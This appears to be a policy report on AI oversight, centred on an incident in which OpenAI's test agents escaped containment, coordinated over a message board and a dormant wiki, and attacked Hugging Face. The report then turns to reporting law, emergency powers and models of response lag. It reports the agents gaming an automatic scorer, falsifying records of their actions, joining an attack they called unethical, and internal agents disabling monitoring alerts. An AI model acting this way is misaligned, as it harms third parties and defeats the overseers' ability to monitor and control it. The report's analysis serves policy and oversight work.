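| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
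| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | It found its agents' connection to the attack, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July |

Hugging Face was compromised about 46 days after the first sighting by staff and 14 days after the first recorded alert. Counted from the sighting, the response lag was 55 days, because the tests did not stop until 20 July. OpenAI made a real attempt to reduce the risk with its repairs of 5 and 6 July, but agents had found another way onto the internet by 8 July.

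OpenAI had plenty of alerts, and its responders found the message board in June and the compromised service in July. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

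The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reported that its agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Neither company reported an injury. The events before 11 July were near misses, and the attack was the kind of smaller harm that could precede a much larger cyberattack.

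### What outside investigators could examine

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

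A mistake in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but still took part. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase quickly joined the attack.

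This finding matters for monitoring because a developer that tested each agent alone would have missed much of the behaviour. Together, the agents achieved things that probably none could have achieved separately. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The investigators had good evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they judged that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions marked in the text. The investigation's scope was a more serious limit. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failure or the quality of the company's own investigation.

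The inquiry therefore does much more to explain why the agents attacked than why people did not stop them. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of the decisions made in May, June and early July. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what the company knew, and when, was still an open question. A regulator would need the answer to decide whether a faster report could have helped.

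### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require a harm, such as an injury, that did not occur in this case. Only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examines each part of that definition and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

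They thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions, but that the agents could also be said to have merely used every available means to complete the task. The investigators' findings, published a month later, provide evidence for both readings. Agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small tests of a method for doing so. But the agents nearly always aimed to fool the automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A court would have to decide whether fooling a scorer counts as subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring".

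Lawyers and journalists also disagree about SB 53's exclusion for evaluations. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a contained environment, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered the incident too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. The finding that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a company without instructions from any human could support the opposite view, but investigators published it sixteen days after Snow testified. A developer facing a 15-day deadline would have had to judge the risk with even less information. Arnold and Llerena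 object to requiring this judgment before a report, because a reporting law should produce the information officials need to assess a danger.

At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan doubted that the law was working at all. She said that no company had met its thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). An Anthropic employee who testified suggested that lawmakers might need to lower the threshold for models too, because less capable models could also do dangerous things. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they called for a stronger SB 53.

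### Why California sued under other laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th and sued on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. Neither law requires the state to prove that anyone died or that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

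Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the case yet.

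The investigation has already produced information that the reporting law did not. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The complaint also cites an early October report by OpenAI that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were doing internal work, so the exclusion for evaluations might not apply to them. Their actions may come closer to meeting SB 53's definition than the better-known attack did, though the state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

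The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of profits from the violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one. A court order on how OpenAI may test its models would probably affect the company much more than the penalty.

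The suit resembles the approach that Dickinson recommends, and it shows that old, general laws can cover conduct that a detailed statute missed. But the state filed it 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and a judgment could take years. Other states have also pressed the company for more transparency through a coalition of attorneys general, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

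### What EU rules required

OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The company found its agents' connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so if the code applied, a report would have been due by 25 July. That deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but the report would have been due twelve days after the attack ended.

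It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act applies once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. It was a commercial product, but OpenAI ran it in the test without its usual safeguards. An official could argue that the law covers a released model that played even a small part in a serious incident, while OpenAI could reply that the version in the test was not the version it sold.

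An earlier incident raises similar doubts. For two months, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The company has since filed a report with the Commission, whose spokesperson would not say when it arrived. Nobody has shown measurable damage to the wiki, so the code set no obvious deadline for reporting the incident. But when an agent finds a channel its developer cannot see, loss of control could plausibly follow.

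The AI Office could ask for more information without settling these questions first. It judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. Anthropic received one because its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, also during tests.

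Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The office had used its new power to demand answers, but nearly five months after the attack it had not announced a finding or an order.

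### If near misses had been reportable

If the law had required OpenAI to report any escape from containment, harmful or not, the deadline would have depended on the number of days allowed and even more on which event those days were counted from.

| Event that starts the clock | Deadline under a 72-hour rule | Deadline under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees disallowed internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
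| Responders trace an alert to the test, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Responders find that agents control a shared service, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| An alert leads to the discovery of OpenAI's role, 19 July | 22 July | 3 August |

The compromise of Hugging Face began on 11 July. A 15-day reporting deadline would have given officials a month's notice if counted from May, but if counted from the alert of 27 June, the report could have arrived during the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have given them eleven days' notice even if counted from the June alert. A short deadline therefore gives some protection when a company is slow to recognise what it has seen.

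OpenAI could have argued for the later dates. The team that noticed the internet access in May may not have thought of it as an escape, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the message board's significance even in July. If a law's deadline runs from when "the developer" discovers an incident, a company may claim that it discovered nothing until the right manager heard about it. Lawmakers could avoid this by having the deadline run from when any employee or contractor has good reason to suspect an escape. The failed attempt of 8 May would be harder to cover, because a deadline can't start until somebody notices the attempt.

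A report in the form California requires would have been of limited use. In its "short and plain statement", the company might have written that agents had reached the internet during training and that it was investigating. To recognise the danger, officials would have needed to know that the agents were sharing information, that the company's controls had failed more than once, and that it planned to continue testing.

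Even with a full report, the Office of Emergency Services would have had no stated power to stop the test. It could have asked questions and alerted the governor or the federal government. The EU AI Office had more expertise but gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. It can now order OpenAI to reduce the risk, if the law covers unreleased models.

A recipient could also have warned others, and Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure is direct evidence that a warning helps. After the disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found the three cases of unauthorised access. An outside company running the test had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models had not escaped, though Anthropic's instructions had told them they had no internet access. If officials had passed on a warning in June, Anthropic and other developers could have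 started looking weeks earlier. Hugging Face could have watched more closely for agents, though it had no particular reason to expect an attack from OpenAI.

It is much less certain that a report would have prevented the attack. On 5 July OpenAI had far more information than any agency would have received and full power to stop, but it resumed testing two days later. Officials would have had to disagree with the company's experts within days and on less evidence. The duty to report might have done more good inside OpenAI, because someone would have had to write down what the agents had done and get a senior person's approval. That could have brought the message board to the attention of leaders who did not yet understand it.

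### Would a ban have stopped the test?

No existing ban on AI would have stopped OpenAI's test. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and even California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed the test as a reasonable evaluation. OpenAI ran it to learn what its models could do before releasing them, which regulators generally encourage.

The law already forbade breaking into another company's computers. An adviser at the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what the agents did, it would probably have violated the main American law against hacking. But that law punishes people who intend to gain access without permission, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked who should be liable when a model carries out an attack without a human actor. The first witness to answer, from Anthropic, talked mainly about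 thresholds.

A ban on connecting hacking tests to the internet might not have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting out. OpenAI had already tried to isolate them, so it could have believed it was complying until they escaped. The ban would have been more likely to prevent Anthropic's incidents, because those tests had open internet access from the start. Anthropic told the hearing that, for the time being, it was running only evaluations without such access.

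A threshold ban tied to containment would have fitted OpenAI's case better. It would have required a developer whose agents had escaped once to stop similar tests until an independent reviewer had checked the repairs. The ban could have applied from late May, or at the latest from 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents controlled part of its research environment. OpenAI paused then, but decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. An outside check would probably have taken longer than two days, and even a week's delay would have kept the tests off until after 11 July. The reviewer might still have missed the remaining weakness, since nobody knew about it before the agents found it.

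Such a rule would have drawbacks. OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, argued that the right response to the attack was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing", because developers need to discover a model's abilities before criminals do. A long halt would delay that discovery, and if every minor escape led to one, staff might hesitate to record escapes at all. But OpenAI held back its evaluations after the attack anyway, at what Lindsay called "no small expense" to its research. The rule would have required a similar interruption some weeks earlier, when it could still have protected Hugging Face.

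## Whether there is enough time between a warning and a response

Monitoring can prevent a catastrophe only if the response to a warning takes effect before the harm occurs. About six weeks passed between the day OpenAI staff first saw agents on the internet and the attack on Hugging Face, which was long enough to halt a test but far too short to pass a law.

### Where the time goes

The response lag has four parts: the time it takes for someone to understand what a signal means (noticing), for that information to reach a person with the power to act (reporting), for that person or a legislature to choose a measure (deciding), and for the measure to reduce the risk (enforcing).

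| Part | A real example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | From the first sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet until the company understood the danger | About 55 days |
| Reporting | California's usual deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| Deciding | From the first flood of Grok's sexual images to the EU's ban on such systems | About 11 months |
| Enforcing | From the date the EU's first bans applied to the date authorities could enforce them | 18 months |

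These examples come from different cases, so adding up their delays does not give the lag for any one danger. Governments rarely publish figures on their own delays. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), on AI in robots and other machines, proposes that governments track how long reports take to arrive and how long institutions take to respond.

Legislatures are slower than developers. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5, and lists a federal measure that took 435 days. But a new model does not always need a new law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover the change, and that a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready. It is more useful to compare the time a response takes with the time left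 before harm. Nobody knows how much time is left, but a simple model can still show which delays matter most.

### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented and do not estimate the real risk. Suppose that usable precursors of a catastrophe arrive *L* times a year on average and each leads to action with probability *p*, so warnings that lead to action arrive *pL* times a year on average. The catastrophe itself occurs at an average rate of *m* per year, and action takes *d* years to take effect.

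If *L* is 10, *p* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.1, there are on average 50 effective warnings for every catastrophe. The chance that an effective warning comes first is therefore 50 in 51, or about 98 percent. The general formula for this chance is *pL*/(*pL* + *m*).

The catastrophe must also not happen while the action is under way. If each short period carries the same small chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is e<sup>−*md*</sup>, or about 90 percent for a one-year delay. Multiplying the two gives the chance that protection is in place first:

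*pL*/(*pL* + *m*) × e<sup>−*md*</sup>

| Chance that a precursor leads to action | Action takes one year | Action takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 96% |
| 26% | 87% | 94% |
| 5% | 75% | 81% |

The middle row uses the earlier example of an incident report that must pass six stages, each of which lets 80 percent of events through. Losing three-quarters of the warnings does little damage here because many remain. When half of all precursors already lead to action, acting on every one would add only about one percentage point, while cutting the delay to three months would add seven. When only 5 percent lead to action, acting on the ignored warnings would help more than responding faster.

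The model assumes that events are independent, that their rates stay constant and that the action works. If the action worked only 80 percent of the time, the 89 percent would fall to 71 percent. Independence is doubtful for an AI system that hides its behaviour, because its ability to hide could make warnings rarer and a catastrophe more likely.

The estimate of ten usable precursors a year may also be far too high or too low. California alleges that OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing, but there might be less than one usable precursor a year for an engineered pathogen. With one precursor a year and a 50 percent chance of action, the result is again 75 percent, because it depends only on the product *pL*.

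### If the danger grows

The assumption that danger stays constant is the least realistic one when capabilities change fast. If *m* instead starts at 0.1 and doubles every 0.3 years, it is about ten times as high after a year. The chance of getting through a delay then depends on the changing rate added up over the whole period, which replaces *md* in the formula. For a one-year delay the total is about 0.39, so the chance is e<sup>−0.39</sup>, or a little under 68 percent.

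| Delay | Chance of no catastrophe if the danger is constant | Chance if it doubles every 0.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| 1 year | 90.5% | 67.5% |
| 18 months | 86.1% | 26.1% |

The danger has little time to grow during a three-month response, so growth barely affects the outcome. In a one-year response, nearly half of the total danger falls in the last three months. Finishing in nine months instead of twelve would raise the chance of completing the response before harm occurs from 67.5 percent to about 82 percent. Cutting three months from any part of a long process would therefore help a great deal, even if the process remained slow.

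The doubling time of 0.3 years comes from a measure of what AI models can do. Nobody has shown that the danger doubles that quickly, or that it grows at a steady rate.

### What METR's time horizons measure

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which predates that estimate, explains the method. METR measures the length of each task by the average time of the people who complete it. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. Comparing the time horizons of models by release date gives the doubling time.

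GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour time horizon does not mean that a model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals about four months of progress at the current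 pace.

It is also unclear whether each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising with task length in the same way beyond about 30 hours. Going from 30 to 60 hours could be much easier or much harder for a model than going from one hour to two.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader objection by comparing benchmark-based time horizons at 80 percent reliability with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly than the trend predicted. Naam derived the benchmark-based estimates from a different capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat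 a benchmark trend as the pace of change in ordinary work.

Evidence about office work applies less to hacking. Office work is often messy and needs reliable results, while an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

Even a perfect measure of time horizons would not measure danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so results on them are weak evidence of whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model's help. Danger also depends on who has access to a model, what it tends to do, how good its safeguards are and how well potential victims defend themselves. Defenders can use better models too. The danger could therefore stay level while the time horizon doubles several times, or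 jump when a model gains one missing ability.

### Legal delays counted in doublings

Time horizons are still useful for showing how much models may change while a government responds.

| Delay | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, California's reporting deadline | 0.14 | 10% |
| 11 months, from the flood of Grok's images to the EU's ban | 3.1 | 8-fold |
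| 18 months, from the EU's first bans to their enforcement | 5 | 32-fold |

The last figure is probably too high for this period, which began in February 2025. METR's original plot had a doubling time of about four months, according to Newsroom America, and at that pace 18 months contain 4.5 doublings, or 23-fold growth. The banned practices did not become 23 times as harmful over that time, since software that infers a worker's mood does not need a long time horizon. Converting months into doublings matters more for a law on frontier models, because legislators might draft it using evidence from models several doublings behind those it will govern.

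A 15-day reporting deadline adds little delay by this measure, and shortening it to 72 hours would cut the delay by only about a tenth of a doubling. The main reason for a short deadline is that an attack may already be under way.

These delays will cover more doublings if progress speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz. That estimate is not based on time horizons, but if their doubling time also fell by half, an 11-month delay would contain six doublings instead of three.

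### What emergency powers could shorten

California may give its officials the power to shut down a dangerous AI system. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) started work on recommendations in September, citing agents that had defeated security controls and people who had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented the recommendations on 18 November. They include state safety standards, independent testing both during training and after release, wider incident reporting, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They came 120 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, and the legislature still has to turn them into law.

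A shutdown power would mainly reduce the time spent deciding on a response and enforcing it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. It would have made little difference at OpenAI, where most of the delay was in noticing what the company's agents had done, and the company stopped the tests itself once it understood. With Grok, most of the delay was in deciding what to do, and governments that could block the service immediately avoided most of that delay.

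Members of Congress want similar powers. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would cover models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, which objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence officials would need. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, adds that it is unclear who would give the order and what exactly they would shut off.

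Vaguely worded emergency powers could delay the response they are meant to speed up, because officials and lawyers would have to argue about the wording during the crisis. Lawmakers could instead name events that justify a temporary order, such as an agent acting outside its test environment. They could also require companies to rehearse a shutdown, since an order only works if someone knows how to carry it out.

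Other measures would help people notice danger sooner. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). But this assessment would come too late for a model that causes harm before its release, as an OpenAI model did in July. California's proposal to require independent testing during training would address that problem more directly.

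### Bans have a response lag too

A ban saves the time needed to decide on a response, but only for dangers already on its list. Noticing and enforcing still take time. When a new danger is not on the list, a prohibition-first government must go through the same stages as a monitoring-first one. The EU already had a list of banned practices when Grok's images spread, but it still needed about 11 months to bring a ban on systems that produce such images into force.

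In the illustrative model with constant danger, suppose a perfectly effective ban covers half of the danger and half of the precursors in advance. The chance of being protected in time against the other half then rises from 89 to 93 percent. Halving the delay for every danger would have the same effect, because *m* and *d* matter only through their product once a warning has led to action. In this comparison, a ban is better if legislators can tell which half to forbid. Otherwise, faster monitoring is better.

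A list can also fail to cover some dangerous systems as technology changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers, so a dangerous system might stay below the threshold.

Governments could also slow the growth of the danger, leaving more time for every stage of the response. California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. If such a cap lengthened the doubling time in the illustration from 0.3 to 0.6 years, the chance of getting through a one-year delay would rise from 67.5 to 83 percent. The state would need that power before the acceleration began, and a cap would have little effect on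 developers that California cannot regulate.

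## The arguments for each approach and the replies

Governments have to choose rules for frontier AI before they know how dangerous it is. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts on limited evidence, its measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that ineffective early measures can become entrenched.

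### The argument for monitoring first

A supporter of monitoring could argue:

1. Nobody can yet specify the harms of frontier AI well enough to forbid what causes them.
2. Early rules tend to misfire and are hard to undo.
3. Useful evidence will come before irreversible harm.
4. Regulators will act on that evidence in time.

If all of this is true, governments lose little by allowing development now and tightening the rules later.

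Experts do disagree widely about the harms. The 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues noted that some experts thought risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought that harm to society as a whole could arise within months. But people can foresee what a harm would be without knowing when it will come. As the same report points out, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. A supporter of monitoring can reply that a law has to forbid something a developer does, and that it is much easier to describe a pandemic than the models that could help start one. This reply works well against bans on capabilities but less well against bans on uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which legislators can describe without understanding the model.

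Early rules can last too long. *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, a newsletter article critical of heavy regulation, cites the US environmental review law that took effect in 1970. It argues that the law's economic drawbacks were obvious almost from the start, but serious efforts at reform came only recently. But a decision to leave a technology alone can be just as hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues draw this lesson from the internet, where early technical choices persisted even as their risks emerged. Supporters of monitoring can answer that a competitor may replace a bad product, while only a legislature can repeal a bad law. Legislatures sometimes act quickly, though. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and had postponed parts of it by summer 2026.

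The main reason to expect early evidence is that AI has mostly improved step by step. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the severe risks of highly capable AI, capabilities usually do not make large jumps if inputs grow continuously, although overall progress may accelerate. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), the economist Gans recommends small experiments, instead of a pause, so that harms are revealed while people can still limit the damage.

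Gradual progress does not guarantee gradual harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after nine successful flights had helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe, even though it expects few sudden jumps in capability. One could reply that Challenger's engineers did have warnings and failed to heed them. This supports the claim that evidence comes before harm, but it also casts doubt on whether people will act on that evidence.

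Much other evidence supports that doubt. OpenAI had alerts for two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and resumed its tests anyway. Regulators also face pressure from the companies they regulate. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation until long after it was needed by insisting that the science was unsettled. Governments can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what they will do. The first International AI Safety Report mentions systems that trigger specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears. But a rule that automatically stops a dangerous model is a threshold ban, so the most convincing defence of monitoring relies on a form of prohibition.

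### The argument for prohibition first

A supporter of bans could argue:

1. Some of the possible harms are irreversible.
2. Legislators can define the dangerous systems or uses well enough.
3. Inspectors can find breaches.
4. The benefits lost are smaller than the harm avoided.
5. Development will not simply move elsewhere.

Critics object that a catastrophe is too speculative to justify a ban, though few deny that it would be irreversible. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. But a government that allows development is also guessing, since it assumes that the probability is low enough. A better objection is that bans can cause irreversible harm too. If a ban delays a cure by two years, nobody can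 compensate the patients who die in the meantime. Supporters of a ban must therefore show that the catastrophe would be much larger than such losses, or much more likely than critics think.

Any definition will be imprecise. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power and cost can be poor measures of risk, and that a ban based on them would need a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and criteria that officials can adjust. But computing power and cost may be the only practical measures until government agencies can evaluate models well. Supporters of bans can add that an imprecise rule may still be worthwhile, like a speed limit that also slows drivers who could safely go faster. That comparison works if the rule's mistakes do little harm. A speed limit usually causes those drivers only a few minutes' delay, but blocking a harmless model that would have helped medical researchers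 could do far more harm.

Inspectors can find a large computing cluster more easily than they can determine what a model can do. The developer's staff are more likely to know, but a ban gives them a reason not to test for a forbidden ability, because finding it would be evidence of an offence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help an opponent in court. To counter this, they would require developers to document their risk assessments and register frontier systems, including those they never release, and would protect and reward whistleblowers. They propose these measures to produce evidence, but the measures would also help enforce a ban.

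The benefits of AI are easier to observe than its catastrophic risks. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. He also warns that even the prospect of stricter law can discourage innovation. The economists Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can reply that most of the benefits observed so far come from systems they would leave legal, such as today's chatbots. Society would lose the contribution of systems that do not exist yet, which is about as uncertain as the harm they might do.

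It is hard to defend the claim that a ban in one country would not drive development elsewhere. Competition led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge, and European orders against Clearview AI have been difficult to enforce. An international ban would depend on verification. The objection that development will move elsewhere is much weaker against bans on uses. A dangerous model may harm a country's citizens wherever its developer is, but the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work benefits employees there whether or not employers elsewhere use it.

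### What economic models add

Economists studied a similar choice long before modern AI. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety regulation. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range and average across companies. The regulator therefore sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Under liability, each company chooses precautions to match its own risk, but it takes too few if it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay the damages in full.

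In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. Liability works better than regulation if companies have assets of $70,000 and a 65 percent chance of facing a lawsuit. Regulation works better if these figures fall to $60,000 and 50 percent. In the first case, using both works better than either alone. The regulator can then lower the required spending on precautions from about $86 to $76 per company, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies spend more than the minimum.

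If companies had ample assets and were certain to face a lawsuit, the result would reverse and liability alone would be best. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, which favours rules that apply before harm. But the regulator in Shavell's model knows at least the average risk, and nobody knows that for frontier AI. Regulation in his model is also a required level of precaution, so the model supports compulsory safety measures at least as much as bans. Gans separately models competing paths for developing a technology and finds that liability and other responses after harm outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios, but that the best approach depends critically on the size of the harm relative to the benefits.

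Other research examines the value of keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible decisions that affect the environment, and the economist Claude Henry published similar work that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the problem as a choice between developing a piece of land permanently and preserving it, which leaves both options open. If people will learn more about the benefits by waiting, preserving the land now is worth more than a simple comparison of average benefits suggests. Economists call the difference option value, or quasi-option value. It exists even when people are not averse to risk, but not when they would learn nothing by waiting.

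An invented example shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose a new kind of system would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years. There is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would also do harm worth 40 a year. Its expected value is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 a year, so if the government allows it now and can never withdraw it, the expected total is 4.

If the government waits a year and learns nothing, it will allow the system in the second year for an expected value of 2, so waiting looks like a mistake. But if research in the first year would reveal whether the system is dangerous, the government will allow it only if it is safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is then worth twice as much as allowing the system immediately, and the option value is 8 − 2 = 6.

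The table shows the expected totals under other assumptions, including a harm of 60 a year instead of 40.

| Can the government stop the system later? | What reveals the danger? | Harm 40: allow now | Harm 40: wait | Harm 60: allow now | Harm 60: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Research without use | 4 | 8 | −4 | 8 |
| No | Only use | 4 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Yes | Research without use | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
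| Yes | Only use | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

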